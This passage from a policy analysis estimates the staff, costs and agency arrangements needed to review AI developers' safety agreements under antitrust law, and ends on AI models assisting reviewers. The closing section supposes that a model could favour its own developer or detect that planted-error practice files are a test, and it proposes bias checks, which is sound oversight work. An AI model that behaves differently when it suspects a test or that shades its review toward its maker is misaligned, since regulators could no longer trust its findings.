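If engineers and economists disagree about a fact, such as whether Developer C's model was ready to launch, the specialist in that subject should decide. Other disagreements are about judgement. Suppose the engineers think the delay would cut the chance of a serious attack by 1 percentage point, and the economists calculate that a cut of 1.2 points is needed to justify the cost. Both estimates are uncertain, so somebody has to decide how far to trust them. At the Antitrust Division that would be the Assistant Attorney General, who should receive a separate signed memo from each group and state in writing which estimates the decision relies on.

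The Division's structure favours economists over engineers. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* lists a chief economist who reports directly to the Assistant Attorney General, but no engineer at that level. A lawyer would probably summarise the engineers' view before it reached the Assistant Attorney General. Appointing a chief evaluator of the same rank as the chief economist would fix this at little cost.

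### How many people

After leave, training and administration, an employee has perhaps 1,500 productive hours a year. If developers file twelve notices a year and each takes 1,200 hours, the average workload is

$$\frac{12 \times 1{,}200}{1{,}500} = 9.6 \text{ full-time staff}$$

That suggests a team of ten, but it assumes that the agency can leave notices in a queue. The July bill sets no deadline for the agency, but a review longer than 30 days would take up more than half of the delay. In an urgent case, people postpone leave and training, so each might work 150 hours in 30 days. At that rate, each open notice needs eight people.

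If notices arrive at random and *m* are open on average, the probability that exactly *k* are open at a given moment is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}\,m^{k}}{k!}$$

Here *m* is 12 × 30/365, or about 0.99.

| Notices open at once | Share of the time | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 8 |
| Two | 18% | 16 |
| Three or more | 8% | 24 or more |

Reviewing three notices at once would take 25 people, including the head of the team. A team of ten would have nothing to review for more than a third of the year and more than it could handle for about a quarter of it. The shortage would often affect developers, because about one notice in four would arrive when at least two others were already open.

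Real notices would probably cluster more than this. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* record 25 requests for business review letters in the ten fiscal years to 2024, an average of 2.5 a year. Eight came in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic prompted several groups of competitors to ask about working together. If requests arrived at random at the average rate, a year that busy would come about once every 240 years. One alarming new model could set off a similar rush of safety agreements.

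### A reserve of experts

Employing ten people permanently and keeping 15 outside experts in reserve would be cheaper than employing all 25 permanently, since most of a permanent staff that size would usually have no notice to work on. The agency would check the experts for conflicts of interest, sign their contracts and obtain any clearances in advance, so that they could start within a day or two. On the assumptions above, each expert would spend about 38 working days a year on notices, well below the 130-day limit for a special government employee.

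The plan's weakness is that the agency will have to compete for experts. When a model alarms the public, developers, journalists and other agencies all call the few specialists who understand it. The agency should pay for a guaranteed number of days and keep more than 15 names on the list. It also has to repeat the conflict-of-interest check for each notice, since an expert with no stake in one agreement may own shares in a party to the next.

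The size of the team depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Average workload in staff | People per open notice | Staff needed to cope at least 95% of the time, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 notices a year | 3.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 notices a year | 19.2 | 8 | 32 |
| 600 hours per notice | 4.8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2,400 hours per notice | 19.2 | 16 | 48 |
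| 60-day deadline | 9.6 | 4 | 16 |

Doubling the number of notices raises the staff needed by only a third, because a larger team absorbs random peaks more easily. Doubling the hours per notice doubles the staff needed, so the estimate of those hours most needs to be accurate. A 60-day deadline would reduce the staff needed by a third, but the agency would reach its decision only as the delay ended.

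### How the estimate compares with real reviews

Nobody has reviewed a notice like this, so the best check on the 1,200 hours is similar work. In 2025 the Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) handled 207 full notices and 140 short declarations, or 347 cases in total. The Department of the Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* lists 138 full-time posts for the work in fiscal 2026. At 1,500 hours per post, that is about 600 hours of Treasury time per case. This figure leaves out the hours worked by the eight other voting agencies, but it includes time that Treasury staff spend looking for unreported deals and helping to monitor more than 200 existing security agreements and conditions.

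Merger investigations take much more staff time. The FTC assigns 224 staff to enforcement against mergers and joint ventures, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification*. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* shows that the FTC opened 20 in-depth investigations in fiscal 2025. If the staff worked only on those investigations, each would take 16,800 hours. The true figure is lower, since the same people also handle shorter inquiries and fight some mergers in court, but it is probably still several times the illustrative 1,200 hours. The illustrative figure therefore looks reasonable for a cooperative group of developers but much too low for a case that ends in court.

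Twelve notices a year may be too many, at least at first. In the ten years to fiscal 2024, companies across all industries made 59 applications for export trade certificates, which give exporters limited protection from antitrust law, and filed 152 new notices of joint research projects, about 15 a year. The research notices are the closest match to those in the July bill, because companies file them to gain legal protection and don't wait for approval. A handful of AI developers might well file only four notices a year. The agency would then have no open notice 72% of the time but would still need eight people whenever one arrived.

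The deadlines and actual times also vary widely.

| Review | Cases | Time allowed | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | 2.5 requests a year | No fixed limit | Often months, sometimes much longer |
| Merger, first look | 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025 | Usually 30 days | The agencies investigated about 10% |
| Merger, in-depth | 41 in fiscal 2025 | 30 more days once the companies have supplied the evidence | Supplying it usually takes months |
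| Foreign investment, declaration | 140 in 2025 | 30 days | 30.1 days on average |
| Foreign investment, notice | 207 in 2025 | 45 days, then up to 45 more | 45.4 days on average, or 82.8 with an investigation |
| Export trade certificate | 6 applications a year | 90 days | The government issued 48 certificates in ten years |

Business reviews appear to be slower than their critics say, judging by the Department's own figures. In fiscal 2015 to 2024, an average of 2.9 requests were pending and 2.5 arrived each year. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough average wait of 14 months. The same calculation with figures from an earlier edition of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* gives almost two years for 1999 to 2008. Both estimates are probably too high for an active request, because some companies let theirs lie dormant and later withdraw them.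 Even so, the process is too slow to use for a 60-day delay.

The Department can work faster when its leaders want it to. In March 2020 it and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Australia's competition authority normally has six months to decide whether an agreement's public benefit outweighs its harm, but it can give temporary permission much sooner. In 2020 it took only days to let supermarkets coordinate supplies.

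CFIUS reviews can take longer than their strict deadlines suggest. Average review times are almost exactly equal to the limits, so a reviewing agency with 30 days should expect to make most of its decisions on day 30. CFIUS also aims to finish every review on time, and reported that it did so in 2024. But companies that need longer can withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. They did this with 51 of the 207 notices in 2025, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reports that almost a quarter of notice reviews since 2022 passed 90 days and ended this way. Lapses in government funding also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. Under the July bill, a shutdown would stop the review while the developers' delay continued.

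The Antitrust Division receives about four terabytes of data a week, and it often needs several weeks to process documents before its lawyers can open them. Senior officials meet regularly to decide which files to load next. If the four developers' release plans waited in that queue for three weeks, the economist would have nine days left. The team needs either its own system for loading documents or first place in the queue.

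Developers could help by filing early, since they can sign an agreement and send the notice months before any model reaches the agreed score. CFIUS comments on draft notices in about five working days on average. If the agency offered a similar service, the four developers could correct an incomplete notice before the 60 days began.

### Sorting notices by difficulty

Merger review works because most deals get only a brief look. The FTC has 17 people who administer merger filings for itself and the Justice Department, and only about 2% of deals lead to an in-depth investigation. CFIUS cleared 67% of its cases in the first stage. An agency reviewing safety agreements could sort its notices into easy and hard cases in the first five days. A two-week delay after a test that an outside evaluator had already repeated would be an easy case. Hard cases would include a new kind of limit with no outside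 check, or a threshold that changed the order in which rivals released their models.

Suppose six of the twelve notices are easy and take 150 hours each, four take 1,200 hours each, and two are hard and take 4,000 hours each. The total is 13,700 hours, or 9.1 full-time staff, so sorting notices by difficulty would hardly shrink the team in this example. It would show that the two hard notices take 58% of the hours. Reviewing a hard notice in 30 days would take 27 people, compared with only nine over 90 days, so hard notices need a second review stage, as mergers have.

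Merging companies generally can't complete their deal until the agencies' legal review period ends. The July bill has no such rule, and a waiting period would defeat the purpose of an urgent safety measure. Congress could instead let a delay begin at once but end protection after 30 days unless the agency cleared it or asked for more time.

Developers would soon learn to write notices that look easy. To catch this, the agency should fully review a random sample of the notices that seem easy, perhaps one in five.

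### What it costs

The cost per employee is fairly consistent across government budgets. The annual budget per employee, including rent and computers, is about $300,000 at the Treasury's CFIUS office, $330,000 at the Antitrust Division and $360,000 at the FTC. Pay and benefits alone are about $239,000 at the FTC. The table uses $350,000 for each permanent employee, and its other inputs are illustrative.

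| Annual cost | Ten staff and a reserve of 15 | 25 permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | $3.50 million | $8.75 million |
| Reserve, 48 days each at $2,000 a day, including ten days of training | $1.44 million | None |
| Computing for tests | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Secure room and classified computers | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| **Total** | **$6.88 million** | **$10.69 million** |

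The computing figure is based on 300 attempts (enough to test for a 1% success rate) at each of ten tasks by each of four models, which makes 12,000 runs per notice. At $10 a run, that costs $120,000 per notice. But if the tasks are long and a run costs $100, computing for twelve notices would cost $14.4 million a year, more than the cost of all the staff. A team with a small budget would have to use fewer attempts and accept more uncertainty, or ask developers to pay for the computing without letting them choose the tests. The secure room would cost almost nothing if the team could share one the Justice Department already has.

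These sums are small compared with the harm at stake. In the earlier example, one 60-day delay cost users $1.2 billion, and the cheaper team's annual budget is about 0.6% of that. Fees could cover that budget. At twelve notices a year, each notice would have to bring in about $573,000, or $143,000 from each of four developers. By comparison, the companies in the largest mergers pay a filing fee of $2.46 million. In fiscal 2025 the Division collected $49.2 million more in merger fees than Congress let it spend, enough to run the team for seven years. Congress would have to approve using that money for the team, because merging companies paid it for merger reviews. The limit on such a team is the supply of people who can test frontier models.

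### One agency, two agencies or a joint team

The agency could employ staff for all six roles itself. Alternatively, a competition authority could send technical questions to an AI office, or the two could form a joint case team with one file, one timetable and one official who signs.

Consultation can require extra staff at both agencies. The AI office would do the work of the evaluation lead, the domain specialist and the security engineer, which totals 600 hours. If ten of the 30 days are spent writing questions, moving files and explaining the answers, each tester has time for only about 100 hours of work, so the AI office needs six people instead of four. The competition authority also needs an extra machine-learning specialist who can ask sensible questions. A joint team avoids most of this extra staffing but probably needs a coordinator.

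| Arrangement | People for one notice | People for three at once | Speed | Duplicated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with all the skills | 8 | 24 | Fastest, once it has hired everyone | Builds tests that the AI office already has |
| Competition authority consults an AI office | 11 | 33 | Loses perhaps ten days to handovers | Both offices read the same evidence |
| Joint case team | 9 | 27 | Close to a single agency | Little, if one official controls the file |

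The single agency has the smallest team, but its testers would have little to do between notices, and people who seldom test new models fall behind quickly. Testers at CAISSI would spend that time evaluating models anyway, which keeps them in practice and makes a joint team cheaper than its headcount suggests.

The Commerce and Justice Departments already work together on export trade certificates, which Commerce issues only if Justice agrees. Foreign-investment review shows the danger of involving too many agencies, since nine have a vote and each may want its own staff to study the case. Merger review avoids this because the two competition agencies agree that only one of them will investigate a given deal.

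A joint team from the Division and CAISSI looks best for the United States, with the Assistant Attorney General signing the decision. This arrangement depends on Congress making clear that CAISSI's testers may read the notice. Otherwise, the Division would need its own testers for most of the technical work.

### AI models as assistants

The Division says manual processes take up to half of its staff's time on basic tasks, and it is planning trials of AI to reduce administrative work. Suppose reading documents, logs and transcripts takes 400 of the 1,200 hours that people spend on a notice. If an AI model does three-quarters of that reading and people spend 60 hours checking it, the total falls to 960 hours, and a 30-day review needs between six and seven people instead of eight. Much larger savings are unlikely while the review needs a person in each of the six roles. A model also can't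 read documents until the Division has loaded them.

The checking has to be systematic. A reviewer could read 300 random documents that the model marked as unimportant. If none of them matters, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the model wrongly dismissed no more than about 1% of the pile. That is good enough for routine emails, but the missed 1% could include the single message that explains why the developers chose a threshold of 70, so lawyers should still read everything from the people who negotiated the threshold.

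A harder problem is that the best models come from frontier developers, four of which are parties to the agreement. A model made by Developer A might be biased toward Developer A's explanations, even if nobody intended it. It might also miss a flaw in Developer A's tests because the same company's methods shaped both the model and the tests. Even if the model is fair, a rival's lawyer will ask why the government used one party's product to review the evidence against that party.

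The agency can test for this bias before relying on a model. Its staff could plant errors in practice files, such as missing logs or mislabelled runs, and put Developer A's name on half of the files and an outsider's name on the rest. If the model found 18 of 20 errors in the outsider's files but only 12 of 20 in Developer A's, the gap would be a warning, though with so few errors it could still be luck. A hundred errors in each set would give a much clearer answer. The agency should repeat the test whenever it changes models. A model might also detect that the practice files are a test, so staff should plant some of the errors in copies of real filings.

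The agency could instead use a model from a company outside the agreement, but that company may gain customers during the delay. Running a downloadable model on the agency's own computers keeps the evidence private, but such a model will usually be weaker. If its maker distilled it from American models, it could also share some of the tendencies of Developer A's models.

Using two models from different developers catches some mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard against bias if both developers signed the agreement, since both want the agency to approve it. A team member should repeat the work without the models for any finding that could change the decision.
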